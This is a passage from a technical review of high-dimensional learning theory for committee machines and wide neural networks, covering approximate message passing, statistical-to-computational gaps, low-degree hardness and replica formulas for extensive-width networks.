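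The vector $T_i$ behaves like a direct observation of the teacher's weights at input $i$ with added Gaussian noise of covariance $\Sigma_i$. Inferring the weights from $T_i$ is the same problem that gives the function $\psi$ in the replica formula, with $\Sigma_i^{-1}$ in place of the accuracy $r$. AMP combines $T_i$ with the prior, and the posterior mean and covariance become the new $\hat w_i$ and $\hat C_i$. For Gaussian weights, the new $\hat w_i$ is $(I+\Sigma_i)^{-1}T_i$.

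The term $-V_\mu e_\mu^{\text{old}}$, which physicists call the Onsager correction, prevents AMP from counting a label's effect on earlier estimates as independent evidence for that label. In the previous iteration, example $\mu$ shifted each estimate $\hat w_i$ by about $\hat C_i\,x_{\mu i}\,e_\mu/\sqrt d$. Each shift is tiny, but AMP's next guess for the example is computed by multiplying each estimate by $x_{\mu i}/\sqrt d$ and summing over all inputs. Since $x_{\mu i}^2$ is never negative, the contributions from these shifts do not cancel, and they sum to exactly $V_\mu e_\mu$.

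The two updates alternate until $\hat w_i$ and $\hat C_i$ stop changing. To predict the label of a new input, AMP computes the guess for its activations and averages the network's output over the remaining uncertainty. Most of the computation in an iteration goes into two multiplications by the table of inputs, but each example also needs integrals over $K$ dimensions, which Aubin and colleagues note slow the algorithm down for $K>2$. In their tests with $K=2$ and random starting values, every run converged. They expect convergence problems if the inputs are not random.

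### Predicting each step

State evolution predicts the overlap between the estimates and the teacher's weights after every iteration. For large $d$ it follows a recursion that contains no randomness:

$$q^{t+1}=2\nabla\psi(r^t),\qquad r^t=2\alpha\nabla\Psi(q^t;\rho).$$

These are the fixed-point equations of the replica formula, used as update rules. In the earlier example of a single sign unit, the values 0.39, 0.46 and 0.48 are the overlaps that AMP reaches after one, two and three steps in a large network. Defilippis and colleagues credit the proof of state evolution for networks of fixed width to a 2023 paper by Gerbelot and Berthier.

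With one order parameter, AMP started from zero overlap stops at the smallest fixed point of its update. A larger overlap makes the labels more informative, and more informative labels lead to a larger overlap, so the update is an increasing function of $q$. If $q^t$ lies below a fixed point, then $q^{t+1}$ cannot lie above it, so the overlap increases from zero until it reaches the smallest one. For Gaussian weights, an update raises $q$ exactly where the free entropy increases with $q$, so AMP stops at the first local maximum. If the free entropy is highest at a larger $q$, the optimal learner achieves that larger overlap but AMP does not.

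If AMP's estimates are identical for all hidden units, they remain identical after every update. The unspecialised solution is therefore a fixed point even where it is unstable, and AMP leaves it only if the estimates differ slightly between units. In a simulation, the random starting values create these differences, which are about 0.01 in overlap when $d=10{,}000$. If each iteration shrinks them, AMP stays unspecialised. If each iteration enlarges them by 10 per cent, they become large after about 50 iterations.

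The proofs cover a fixed number of iterations as $d$ grows, but the number needed to amplify a random difference grows like $\ln d$. Theorists usually avoid this problem by giving the algorithm a very small amount of information about the teacher.

### Two hidden units

Aubin and colleagues tested AMP on sign committees with $K=2$ and $d=10{,}000$. For each amount of data, they ran it to convergence on ten random instances, and the average errors and overlaps closely matched the predictions of state evolution.

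With Gaussian weights there is no gap. The transition at $\alpha\approx2.04$ is continuous, so AMP and the optimal learner specialise together.

Binary weights produce a first-order transition, and AMP falls behind:

| $\alpha$ | Examples for $d=10{,}000$ | Optimal learner | AMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.54 | fewer than 15,400 | unspecialised | unspecialised, optimal |
| 1.54 to 1.58 | 15,400 to 15,800 | zero error | unspecialised |
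| 1.58 to 1.99 | 15,800 to 19,900 | zero error | specialised, but still makes errors |
| above 1.99 | more than 19,900 | zero error | zero error |

Between 1.54 and 1.99, the data determine the teacher completely, yet AMP does not find it. Physicists call such a range a hard phase, and computer scientists call it a statistical-to-computational gap. The gap is modest here, since 30 per cent more data closes it. The simulations support the two AMP thresholds, but the value 1.54 comes only from the free-entropy formula, because finding the optimal solution directly would take exponential time.

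### Large committees of sign units

Aubin and colleagues concluded that, for large $K$, AMP stays on the plateau until $\alpha$ is at least of order $K^2$, so the gap grows with the network's width.

The $K^2$ scaling comes from a small term that the large-$K$ formula for the error omits. On the plateau, each student unit has an overlap of about $1/K$ with each teacher unit. A little specialisation raises the overlap of a matched pair to about $q_d+1/K$. The correlation between the two units' votes depends on the arcsine of this overlap, whose cubic term contains $q_d^2/(2K)$. The gain per example from a small nonzero $q_d$ is therefore of order $q_d^2/K$. The penalty for learning $K-1$ further directions is of order $Kq_d^2$ per input dimension, so the gain from $\alpha$ examples per dimension matches this penalty only when $\alpha$ is of order $K^2$. At smaller $\alpha$, each AMP iteration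 shrinks $q_d$.

In a committee with $K=100$ and $d=10{,}000$, AMP needs on the order of $K^2d$ examples, or 100 million, compared with 7.65 million for the optimal learner. The scaling argument does not determine the constant factor multiplying $K^2d$.

### The noise sensitivity exponent

ReLU committees do not have this problem, and Defilippis and colleagues traced the difference to a single number that depends only on the activation function $g$. For a standard Gaussian $z$, the noise sensitivity exponent $\beta_\star$ is the smallest whole number $k$ for which

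$$\mathbb E\big[g(z)^k\,(z^2-1)\big]\neq0.$$

It is unrelated to the inverse temperature $\beta$. The factor $z^2-1$ is positive for large $|z|$ and negative for small $|z|$, so the average shows whether $g^k$ tends to be larger at the extremes or near zero.

For $k=1$ this is the average second derivative $\langle g''\rangle$ from the high-temperature theory. It is nonzero for ReLU, so ReLU has $\beta_\star=1$. It is zero for the hyperbolic tangent, but $\tanh^2 z$ grows with $|z|$, so $\beta_\star=2$. Larger values of $\beta_\star$ need careful tuning. Defilippis and colleagues found numerically that no even polynomial of degree below 20 has an exponent above 2.

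The exponent is easiest to understand for one hidden unit with an even activation and noisy labels, $y=\sqrt\lambda\,g(z)+\xi$, where $z$ is the teacher's activation and $\xi$ is Gaussian noise of unit variance. An even activation hides the sign of $z$, so AMP can get started only by learning from the labels whether $z^2$ is large or small. It succeeds once $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold given by

$$\frac1{\alpha}=\mathbb E_y\Big[\big(\mathbb E[z^2-1\mid y]\big)^2\Big].$$

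When the signal is weak, one can expand the probability of a label in powers of $\sqrt\lambda\,g(z)$. The term of order $k$ contributes $\lambda^{k/2}\,\mathbb E[g(z)^k(z^2-1)]$ to the inner average, so the first nonzero contribution comes from $k=\beta_\star$. Its square is of order $\lambda^{\beta_\star}$, which gives a threshold of order $\lambda^{-\beta_\star}$. The optimal learner needs only $\alpha$ of order $1/\lambda$ for any $\beta_\star$.

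In a wide committee, the other units act as noise for any one unit. Each unit contributes about $1/K$ of the output variance, and the sum of the others is nearly Gaussian, so $\lambda$ is of order $1/K$. For even activations, Defilippis and colleagues prove that AMP specialises at $\alpha$ of order $K^{\beta_\star}$. With $K=100$ and $\beta_\star=2$, AMP needs on the order of 10,000 examples per input dimension, while the optimal learner needs on the order of 100. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026), a companion paper, applies the same reasoning to units of unequal importance.

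Activations that are not even let the student learn the sum of the teacher's weight vectors first. For these, Defilippis and colleagues have a calculation for large $K$ instead of a proof, and it assumes that all hidden units play equivalent roles. Let $c_1=\mathbb E[g(z)z]$ and $c_2=\mathbb E[g(z)(z^2-1)]$. Once the student knows the sum, each AMP iteration multiplies a small $q_d$ by

$$\tilde\alpha\,\frac{c_2^2}{\operatorname{Var}g(z)-c_1^2}.$$

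If $\beta_\star=1$, $c_2$ is nonzero and AMP specialises as soon as this factor exceeds 1. For ReLU that happens at $\tilde\alpha=(\pi-2)/2\approx0.57$, the same value that Afanah and Rosenow obtained for the zero-temperature transition with the replica method. In the large-$K$ equations, AMP recovers a noiseless ReLU teacher exactly from about 1.03 examples per weight, compared with 1 for the optimal learner, so a wide ReLU committee also has a gap, but of only about 3 per cent.

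If $\beta_\star>1$, then $c_2=0$ and the factor vanishes. Defilippis and colleagues conclude that AMP stays unspecialised at least while $\alpha$ is much smaller than $K^{3/2}$.

### Why $K^{3/2}$ and $K^2$ do not conflict

Both powers are lower bounds on what AMP needs, and a threshold of order $K^2$ satisfies both. The exponent $3/2$ comes from the limited precision of the calculation. Defilippis and colleagues compute the information per example up to an error of order $K^{-1/2}$. This error is multiplied by $\alpha$, so once $\alpha$ reaches $K^{3/2}$ it could be as large as the penalty for specialising, which is of order $K$. Beyond that point, their expansion does not determine what AMP does. They say the $K^{3/2}$ bound is probably not tight, and they leave open whether $K^{\beta_\star}$ is correct for non-even activations.

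The models also differ. Aubin and colleagues studied sign units with a final majority vote, whereas Defilippis and colleagues studied committees that output the sum of their units.

| Activation | $\beta_\star$ | AMP specialises at $\alpha$ of order | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, GELU | 1 | $K$ | large-$K$ calculation |
| $z^4-6z^2+3$ | 2 | $K^2$ | theorem for even activations |
| tanh, erf | 2 | at least $K^{3/2}$, probably $K^2$ | large-$K$ calculation |
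| sign, with majority vote | none | at least $K^2$ | large-$K$ calculation |

In the high-temperature theory of Biehl and colleagues, the erf committee's unspecialised state loses stability at order $K^2$, which supports the guess of $K^2$.

Even powers of the sign function equal 1 and its odd powers are odd functions, so the average that defines the exponent $\beta_\star$ is zero for every $k$. Taken literally, the scaling $K^{\beta_\star}$ would then mean that AMP never specialises, yet it does so at $\alpha\approx2.04$ in a committee of two. The exponent applies to a student that has no information about the teacher, while the $q_d^2/(2K)$ term appears only because the student has already learned the sum. Information about the sum also matters for odd activations, so a general formula probably has to include it.

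### Does the failure of AMP rule out every efficient algorithm?

Aubin and colleagues took the failure of AMP as a strong sign that no efficient algorithm exists in the hard phase. In all models studied until then in the Bayes-optimal setting, no known method had a lower generalisation error than AMP. This evidence covers only known methods, so a new one could still do better.

*Almost Sharp Equivalence between Approximate Message Passing and Low-Degree Polynomials* (Li, 2026) explains that standard complexity assumptions such as P ≠ NP are poorly suited to problems with random inputs. Researchers therefore prove that restricted classes of algorithms must fail. Defilippis and colleagues cite two proofs that AMP is the best first-order iterative method. These methods, which include many forms of gradient descent, use the data only by multiplying vectors by the data matrix and applying simple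 functions to the results.

Low-degree polynomials are a much broader class of algorithms, which estimate each unknown quantity with a polynomial in the data whose coefficients are optimal for the problem. According to a widely used heuristic, polynomials whose degree grows like the logarithm of the problem size can do whatever polynomial-time algorithms can. Higher degrees correspond to longer running times.

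The sharpest comparison with AMP concerns the spiked Wigner model, in which the learner sees an $N\times N$ matrix

$$Y=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\theta\theta^{\mathsf T}+\text{Gaussian noise}$$

and must recover the hidden vector $\theta$. In May 2026 Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, still described the rigorous evidence for AMP's optimality as limited, because the proofs covered only polynomials of constant degree. Li then showed that no polynomial of degree much smaller than $N^{1/60}$ beats AMP, provided the entries of $\theta$ have a nonzero mean.

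In *Degree-o(n) optimality of Approximate Message Passing* (November 2026), Fu, Jones and colleagues extended this to every degree that grows more slowly than $N$, whether or not the mean is zero. Their result requires AMP to stop at a stable fixed point, which it does for almost every signal strength. At the exceptional strengths, they still show that polynomials of degree much smaller than $N^{1/5}$ cannot beat AMP. They also show that polynomials of degree proportional to $\ln N$ can match AMP, and that for typical signal strengths and bounded entries, a degree proportional to $N$ suffices to approach the optimal error. If the heuristic is right, beating AMP in this model takes nearly exponential time.

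That evidence is strong, but it concerns a different problem. The spiked Wigner model has no labels and no hidden units to match, and neither Li nor Fu and colleagues prove anything about committee machines. Fu and colleagues believe their method could extend to other models in which AMP may be optimal.

In *The Generative Leap*, Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025) prove a low-degree bound for multi-index models, the class that contains committees of fixed width. They show that polynomial tests need roughly $d^{\ell/2}$ examples, where the whole number $\ell$ depends on how the labels are made. This settles the power of $d$ but not the constant or the dependence on $K$. The bound cannot distinguish $1.54d$ examples from $1.99d$, or $Kd$ from $K^2d$, so it neither confirms nor rules out the gaps in committees.

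### Problems where AMP is not the best

Tensor PCA is the task of finding a hidden vector in a noisy array with three or more indices. Fu and colleagues cite it as a prime example of a model where low-degree polynomials do better than AMP. So even if the low-degree heuristic is completely reliable, AMP's failure alone does not show that a problem is hard.

Phase retrieval is the problem of learning $w$ from labels $y=|w\cdot x|$, so it is a committee of one unit with activation $|x|$. When the data are noiseless, Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, solve it in polynomial time from only $d+1$ examples, fewer than AMP needs. An earlier lattice method had done the same.

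Any $d+1$ inputs in $d$ dimensions satisfy some linear relation $\sum_\mu a_\mu x_\mu=0$, so the numbers $a_\mu y_\mu$ must add up to zero once each has the right sign. Finding the signs means finding a relation with whole-number coefficients among these numbers, which the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) lattice algorithm can do quickly. Once the signs are known, $w$ follows from linear equations.

This works only if the labels are accurate to a very large number of digits. There are $2^{d+1}$ ways to choose the signs, and some wrong choices bring the sum exponentially close to zero by chance, so the noise has to be smaller still. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (Zadik and colleagues, 2021) compares lattice methods to Gaussian elimination, which learns parities (whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones) from noiseless data. Both break down with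 a small amount of noise. For this reason, *Optimal Spectral Recovery of a Planted Vector in a Subspace* (2021) stresses that the low-degree conjecture was meant only for problems with at least a constant amount of noise per input.

Noise can also make a problem provably hard under standard assumptions, as Song and colleagues show for a single unit whose activation is a rapidly oscillating cosine. If the noise shrinks only as a power of $1/d$, any polynomial-time learner could be turned into a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that are assumed to be hard in modern cryptography. Nobody has such a proof for the smoother units of an ordinary committee.

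How much these exceptions matter depends on the committee. Lattice methods need labels with many digits, so they do not appear to overcome the hard phases of sign committees, whose labels are ±1. Gaussian elimination can learn parities even though their labels are also single bits, but it relies on exact algebra that has no obvious equivalent for a sign committee with Gaussian inputs. Noiseless soft committees are more vulnerable to lattice methods, because their real-valued labels are exact and the predicted jump to perfect recovery at one example per weight depends on that exactness. The theorem of Defilippis and colleagues for even activations includes a fixed amount of label noise, which the known lattice methods cannot tolerate.

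## Networks as wide as their input

A hidden layer of $K=\gamma d$ units has $\gamma d^2$ weights, so a learner needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to determine them. Cui, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2023), in *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, found that when the number of examples $n$ is only proportional to $d$, kernel methods, which fit a linear model to a fixed set of features of the input, already reach the Bayes-optimal error, so a neural network has no advantage over them. When $n$ is of order $d^2$, kernel methods can learn only a quadratic approximation of the teacher, while the error of a neural network can go to zero. Cui and colleagues left the theory of this regime as an open challenge.

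The measure of data is now $\alpha_2=n/d^2$. The teacher's labels are

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}v_l\,g(h_l)+\sqrt\Delta\,\xi,\qquad h_l=\frac{w_l\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise and the readout weights $v_l$ have a mean square of 1. The errors below are mean squared errors of the posterior mean, without the factor ½ and without the unavoidable noise $\Delta$.

### Why the fixed-width calculation breaks down

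The replica calculation for fixed $K$ optimises over the overlaps instead of integrating over them, which works only because there are few of them. When $K=\gamma d$, the number of overlaps and the exponent in the integral are both of order $d^2$. The number of possible overlap matrices then affects the integral as much as the exponent does, so optimising over the overlaps no longer works.

Small overlaps also matter. Two unrelated units have an overlap of about $1/\sqrt d$, whose square is about $1/d$. The covariance between the teacher's and student's outputs contains the sum of these squares over all $K^2$ pairs of units, divided by $K$, which is about $K/d$. This term vanishes in a narrow committee but equals $\gamma$ here. The large-$K$ formulas of the earlier sections avoid both problems by letting $d$ go to infinity before $K$.

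Barbier and colleagues give another reason to doubt the older methods. The replica calculation for fixed $K$ and approximate message passing both reduce learning to small inference problems, such as estimating the weights of one input at a time. But in a wide network, the labels depend on a large matrix built from all the weights, and correlations between its entries affect the result. Earlier message-passing algorithms for such problems did not converge properly or match their own theory.

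### Linear, quadratic and higher parts

One can write the activation function as a sum of Hermite polynomials:

$$g(h)=\mu_0+\mu_1h+\frac{\mu_2}{2}(h^2-1)+\frac{\mu_3}{6}(h^3-3h)+\dots$$

For a standard Gaussian $h$, these polynomials are uncorrelated, and each $\mu_\ell$ is the average of the product of $g$ and the degree-$\ell$ polynomial. The degree-$\ell$ term contributes $\mu_\ell^2/\ell!$ to the variance of $g$. The coefficients $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages $c_1$ and $c_2$ from the theory of message passing.

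Applying this expansion to every unit splits the teacher's output into parts. The linear part depends on the weights only through the vector $\sum_lv_lw_l$, and the quadratic part only through the symmetric matrix

$$S=\frac1{\sqrt{Kd}}\sum_{l=1}^{K}v_l\,w_lw_l^{\mathsf T}.$$

The cubic part depends on an array with three indices, and so on. The constant $\mu_0$ plays no role in what follows. For $d=200$ and readouts that average zero, the parts compare as follows:

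| Part | Unknown numbers | Share of variance, ReLU | Share of variance, tanh(2x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 200 | 73% | 84% |
| Quadratic | 20,100 | 23% | 0% |
| Cubic and higher | 1.35 million for the cubic part alone | 3% | 16% |

At $\alpha_2=1$ the student has 40,000 examples, enough to learn the linear part essentially perfectly. The number of examples is also comparable to the number of entries in $S$, so the student can learn much of the quadratic part. It can do this without finding any of the teacher's units, because very different sets of units can produce nearly the same $S$.

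The cubic part has far too many entries to estimate one by one. But with $\gamma=\frac12$ all of them come from the same 20,000 weights, so a student that recovers the units gets the cubic part and everything above it for free. Until then, it cannot predict these parts at all, and they act on its labels like additional Gaussian noise. The variance of this noise is $G(1)$, where

$$G(q)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}\,q^\ell.$$

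It is 0.011 for ReLU and 0.103 for tanh(2x).

### Quadratic units

Theorists first solved the problem for an activation with no higher parts. In *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024) studied units that output $h_l^2$, with equal readouts and Gaussian weights.

Nobody can recover the units of such a teacher. For two units, for example,

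$$h_1^2+h_2^2=\Big(\frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}\Big)^2,$$

so the weight vectors $(w_1\pm w_2)/\sqrt2$ define exactly the same function as $w_1$ and $w_2$. Gaussian weights are also equally likely before and after this change, so the prior does not help either. The same holds for any rotation among the $K$ units. All that the student can learn is the matrix $S$, and there is no specialisation.

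Each label is a linear measurement of $S$ once one subtracts a constant and rescales. This resembles learning a single unit, with the $d^2$ entries of a matrix in place of $d$ weights, except that the entries depend on one another. The problem behind $\psi$, in which someone reveals the weights of one input with Gaussian noise, therefore becomes matrix denoising. The learner sees $S+\sqrt t\,Z$, where $Z$ is a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise, and must estimate $S$. The distribution of $S$ has no preferred directions, so the best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and corrects only its eigenvalues. Its error, scaled so that it is 1 without any information, is

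$$F(t)=t-\frac{4\pi^2}{3}\,t^2\int\rho_t(\lambda)^3\,d\lambda,$$

where $\rho_t$ is the density of the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix.

For noiseless labels, the result of Maillard and colleagues is equivalent to a single equation for $t$:

$$t=\frac{F(t)}{2\alpha_2}.$$

The whole dataset is equivalent to one observation of $S$ with noise $t$, and the optimal error is $F(t)$. The noise comes from the student's remaining uncertainty about $S$, and averaging over more data reduces it.

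The error falls smoothly from 1 and reaches zero at

$$\alpha_2=\gamma-\frac{\gamma^2}2\;\;(\gamma\le1),\qquad\alpha_2=\frac12\;\;(\gamma\ge1).$$

This matches the number of unknowns. A symmetric matrix has about $d^2/2$ independent entries, and one of rank $K<d$ has about $Kd-K^2/2$. With $d=200$ and $K=100$, the student has 20,000 weights but needs about 15,000 examples, because the other 5,000 or so numbers describe only how the units are rotated among themselves.

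For a hidden layer that is large but narrow relative to the input, the error as a function of $\tilde\alpha=n/(Kd)$ stays at 1 up to $\tilde\alpha=\frac12$ and then follows $4\tilde\alpha(1-\tilde\alpha)$ down to zero at $\tilde\alpha=1$. Maillard and colleagues obtain the same curve by solving the fixed-$K$ theory and then letting $K$ grow, so the two theories agree in this regime.

### GAMP-RIE

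The same paper introduces an algorithm that reaches this error, called GAMP-RIE. The name stands for generalised approximate message passing with a rotationally invariant estimator. It repeats three steps:

1. From the current estimate of $S$, it predicts every label, with an Onsager correction like the one in ordinary AMP.
2. It combines the prediction errors into a correction to the estimate. The corrected matrix behaves like $S$ plus Gaussian noise.
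3. It denoises this matrix by keeping the eigenvectors and adjusting the eigenvalues.

Maillard and colleagues ran the algorithm on networks with $d=100$ and $d=200$ and $\gamma=0.5$, with and without noise. The errors, averaged over eight runs, agreed closely with the predicted optimum. In every case they examined, the equations for the algorithm had a single fixed point, so they found no gap between the best possible error and the error an efficient algorithm can reach. Such a gap exists for a single quadratic unit, where message passing needs about 1.13 examples per weight and the optimal learner needs 1.

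The 2024 derivation used the replica method and a proof sketch that relied on two conjectures. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, then proved the formula for labels with some Gaussian noise. They first show that Gaussian matrices can replace the input-dependent measurement matrices, and then use adaptive interpolation. Their proof covers every width ratio except $\gamma=1$, where a technical inequality is missing.

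A direct extension to cubic units would require knowing the best way to denoise a three-index array built from order $d$ units. Maillard and colleagues describe this denoising problem as completely open.

### General activation functions

Barbier and colleagues avoided this obstacle in May 2025. With order $d^2$ examples, a student can learn the higher-order parts only through the hidden units, so the theory does not require denoising a three-index array. It requires only the overlaps of matched units and one further number for the quadratic part.

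The derivation assumes that, for a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of posterior draws are jointly Gaussian. In their October 2025 paper, they tested this on a ReLU network with $d=300$ and found that the joint distribution matched the predicted Gaussian to within about 1.5 per cent on average, as measured by its moment generating function. The error then depends only on the covariance $C$ between the outputs of the teacher and a posterior draw, which is

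$$C=\mu_1^2+\frac{\mu_2^2}2R_2+\mathbb E_v\big[v^2\,G(Q(v))\big].$$

The three terms belong to the linear, quadratic and higher parts. The first has its maximum value because the student knows the linear part. The other two contain the order parameters:

- $R_2=\frac1K\sum_{l,l'}v_lv_{l'}\,q_{ll'}^2$ measures how well the student's matrix $S$ agrees with the teacher's. It includes all the tiny overlaps between unmatched units.
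- $Q(v)$ is the average overlap of matched units with readout weight $v$. It is a function because units with large readouts affect the labels more and are easier to recover. With equal readouts it is a single number, like $q_d$ in a narrow committee.

The small overlaps have a negligible effect on the higher-order terms. Their cubes are of order $d^{-3/2}$, so the sum of $K^2$ of them, divided by $K$, tends to zero as the network grows.

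If the student knew everything, $R_2$ would be $R_{\max}=1+\gamma\bar v^2$, where $\bar v$ is the mean readout, and $Q$ would be 1. The Bayes-optimal error is the difference between $C$ at these values and its actual value:

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mu_2^2}2\,(R_{\max}-R_2)+G(1)-\mathbb E_v\big[v^2G(Q(v))\big].$$

### The free entropy, term by term

The order parameters follow from a free entropy, given here per $d^2$:

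$$\begin{aligned}f={}&\alpha_2\,\phi(C)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_v\Big[\psi(\hat Q(v))-\tfrac12Q(v)\hat Q(v)\Big]\\&+\tfrac14(R_{\max}-R_2)\hat R_2-\big[\iota(\tau+\hat R_2)-\iota(\tau)\big].\end{aligned}$$

The variables with hats are auxiliary, like $r$ in the fixed-$K$ formula, and all of them take stationary values. As before, the solution with the largest $f$ describes the optimal learner.

The first term is larger when predictions are better. With Gaussian label noise, $\phi$ is $-\frac12\ln(\Delta+\varepsilon)$ plus a constant. The second term penalises alignment between the units and the teacher's. It contains the function $\psi$ for a single weight observed with noise, and only this term depends on whether the weights are Gaussian or binary.

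The remaining terms give the information needed to learn $S$. The function $\iota(x)$ is the information that an observation of $S$ with accuracy $x=1/t$ provides, and its slope is $\frac14F(1/x)$. A student that has partly recovered the units already has some information about $S$, equivalent to an observation with accuracy $\tau$, so these terms include only the information beyond that. For equal readouts, the condition $F(1/\tau)=1-Q^2$ determines $\tau$.

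Fixing $R_2$ was the hardest step of the derivation, because it constrains fourth powers of the weights, whereas an ordinary overlap involves only products of two weights. To do this, Barbier and colleagues treated $S$ itself as the unknown. They replaced its true distribution, given the overlaps of the units, with a simpler one that has the same second moment and retains the correlations typical of a matrix built from units. A known matrix integral from random matrix theory then gives $\iota$.

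### The universal phase

With little data, the best solution has $Q(v)=0$ for all units. It does not depend on the distribution of the hidden weights beyond their mean and variance, which is why Barbier and colleagues call it universal. Setting $Q=0$ in the equations leaves

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mu_2^2}2F(t)+G(1),\qquad t=\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\alpha_2\,\mu_2^2}.$$

This is the quadratic-unit problem again, with the higher parts as extra noise.

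For tanh(2x), $\mu_2=0$, so the error stays at $G(1)=0.103$ throughout the universal phase, even as the amount of data grows. The student has already learned the linear part of the target, there is no quadratic part, and the student cannot learn the higher-order parts until its hidden units specialise.

For ReLU, the error starts at $0.080+0.011=0.091$, the height of the plateau in a narrow ReLU committee, and then falls as the student learns $S$. The curve is easy to calculate when $\gamma$ is large and the readouts average zero. The entries of $S$ are then nearly independent, and $F(t)=t/(1+t)$. With $\Delta=0.1$, the universal solution has an error of 0.050 at $\alpha_2=1$ and 0.022 at $\alpha_2=5$. The error of this solution can never go below 0.011.

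### The specialised phase

Past a critical amount of data, a solution with positive $Q$ has the larger free entropy. When $\mu_2=0$, the terms for $S$ cancel. For equal readouts and Gaussian weights, dividing $f$ by $\gamma$ then gives the free entropy per weight,

$$-\frac{\tilde\alpha}2\ln\big(\Delta+G(1)-G(Q)\big)+\tfrac12\big[Q+\ln(1-Q)\big],$$

up to a constant. Except for the label noise, this is the formula for a large soft committee that is much narrower than its input, so the width ratio $\gamma$ matters only through the number of examples per weight. For tanh(2x) with $\Delta=0.1$, it gives a jump at roughly 3.5 examples per weight. With $\gamma=0.5$ this is $\alpha_2\approx1.8$, and the error drops from 0.10 to about 0.05. The transition is abrupt for the same reason as in narrow committees of S-shaped units, since $G$ starts with a cubic term.

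Width has a larger effect for ReLU. In a narrow committee, specialisation starts gradually because even a small overlap helps with the quadratic part of the labels. A wide student can learn that part without specialising, which removes most of the early benefit of specialising. Barbier and colleagues find that a wide ReLU network with equal readouts also has a metastable universal state.

Unequal readouts make specialisation start earlier, beginning with the units that have the largest readouts. They also shrink the range of $\alpha_2$ in which two solutions coexist.

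### Simulations of the two solutions

Barbier and colleagues tested the two solutions separately. For the specialised one, they sampled the posterior starting from the teacher's weights, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the posterior's slope with random kicks. The networks had $d=200$, $K=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, with ReLU or tanh(2x) units and equal, four-valued or Gaussian readouts. Half the error of single posterior samples, averaged over 12 datasets, closely followed the specialised solution, even where that solution is only metastable.

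The same starting point also tests the universal phase. In a ReLU network with equal readouts at $\alpha_2=1$, the student started with the correct hidden units, but the cubic and higher overlaps fell to zero while $R_2$ settled at its predicted value. With Gaussian readouts at $\alpha_2=3$, the higher overlaps stayed positive and agreed with the theory.

GAMP-RIE can be extended to general activations by treating their higher-order parts as noise. The extended algorithm works only with the matrix $S$, so it cannot specialise, and its error follows that of the universal solution even where the specialised solution is better. Monte Carlo and Adam also often get stuck near the universal solution when started at random.

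They repeated the comparison for binary weights with $d=150$, $\gamma=0.5$ and three polynomial activations, using a Monte Carlo method for discrete weights. The results again matched both solutions. This matters because the quadratic-unit theory relies on Gaussian weights, whose distribution, unlike that of binary weights, is unchanged by any rotation.

A simulation can stay in a metastable state, so these tests are stronger evidence for the predicted error of each solution than for the predicted transition point. The predicted transition point depends largely on the free-entropy formula.

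Barbier and colleagues also compared the optimal network with a random-feature model, which fixes its hidden weights at random values and trains only the readouts. For $d=150$ and $K=75$, the network had a lower error with 11,325 adjustable weights than the random-feature model had with 33,750.

### Which formulas are exact?

For one hidden layer, Barbier and colleagues conjecture that the theory is exact when $\mu_2=0$, a condition that tanh satisfies, and they have a partial proof for a special case. They make no such claim for ReLU and other activations with a quadratic part, because the simplified distribution of $S$ may be only an approximation. The May paper calls its general formula "a tractable approximation".

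Quadratic units allow a direct test of the general theory, because Xu and colleagues proved the correct answer for them. Their formula agrees with the universal solution at every amount of data, as it must if nobody can recover the units. The general theory gives the same result for $\gamma$ above about 1. For smaller $\gamma$, the numerical solution of its equations favours a state with $Q>0$, which is impossible, but the resulting error in the free entropy is never more than about 1 per cent. Barbier and colleagues could not tell whether the theory's formula or the numerical calculation was at fault, because the free entropy hardly changes with $Q$ and its matrix terms are hard to compute accurately.

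Expanding the formula for small $Q$ suggests that the formula is at fault. For quadratic units with equal readouts, a small overlap changes the free entropy by about

$$\tfrac14Q^2\,(1-F-\gamma),$$

where $F$ is the remaining error in $S$. The $-\gamma$ is the cost of aligning the units, and $1-F$ comes from the information about $S$ that the aligned units supposedly provide. For $\gamma<1$ the sum becomes positive once the student knows $S$ well enough, so the formula rewards a recovery of units that cannot happen. This matches the range of widths in which the numerical solution goes wrong.

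The ReLU formula contains the same contribution, which may place the start of specialisation too early in networks narrower than their input. Because the free entropy is so flat in $Q$, a 1 per cent error could shift the transition by considerably more than 1 per cent. The predicted errors are probably more reliable, because they match the simulations well.

### Two hidden layers

The October paper extends the theory to deeper networks. For two hidden layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, it assumes the activation has no constant or quadratic part, as with tanh. Because tanh has a linear part, the output also depends on the product $W_2W_1$. A student can learn some of this product without recovering either matrix, just as it can learn $S$ without recovering units, so the theory needs a separate overlap for the product.

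The output depends on the first layer partly through effective readouts, $u=W_2^{\mathsf T}v/\sqrt{K_2}$, where $K_2$ is the width of the second layer. There are only $K_1$ of them, one per first-layer unit, so the student needs almost no data to learn them. They are approximately Gaussian even if all the final readouts are equal, so some first-layer units always matter more than others.

For an activation scaled to unit variance, the covariance between the outputs of teacher and student is

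$$C=\mu_1^4+\mu_1^2\,\mathbb E_u\big[u^2G(Q_1(u))\big]+\mathbb E_v\Big[v^2G\Big(\mu_1^2Q_{21}(v)+\mathbb E_u\big[Q_2(v,u)\,G(Q_1(u))\big]\Big)\Big],$$

where $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_{21}$ are the overlaps for the first layer, the second layer and the product. The second-layer overlap appears only multiplied by $G(Q_1)$. If the first layer has not specialised, aligning the second does not improve the predictions, so the first layer has to specialise first.

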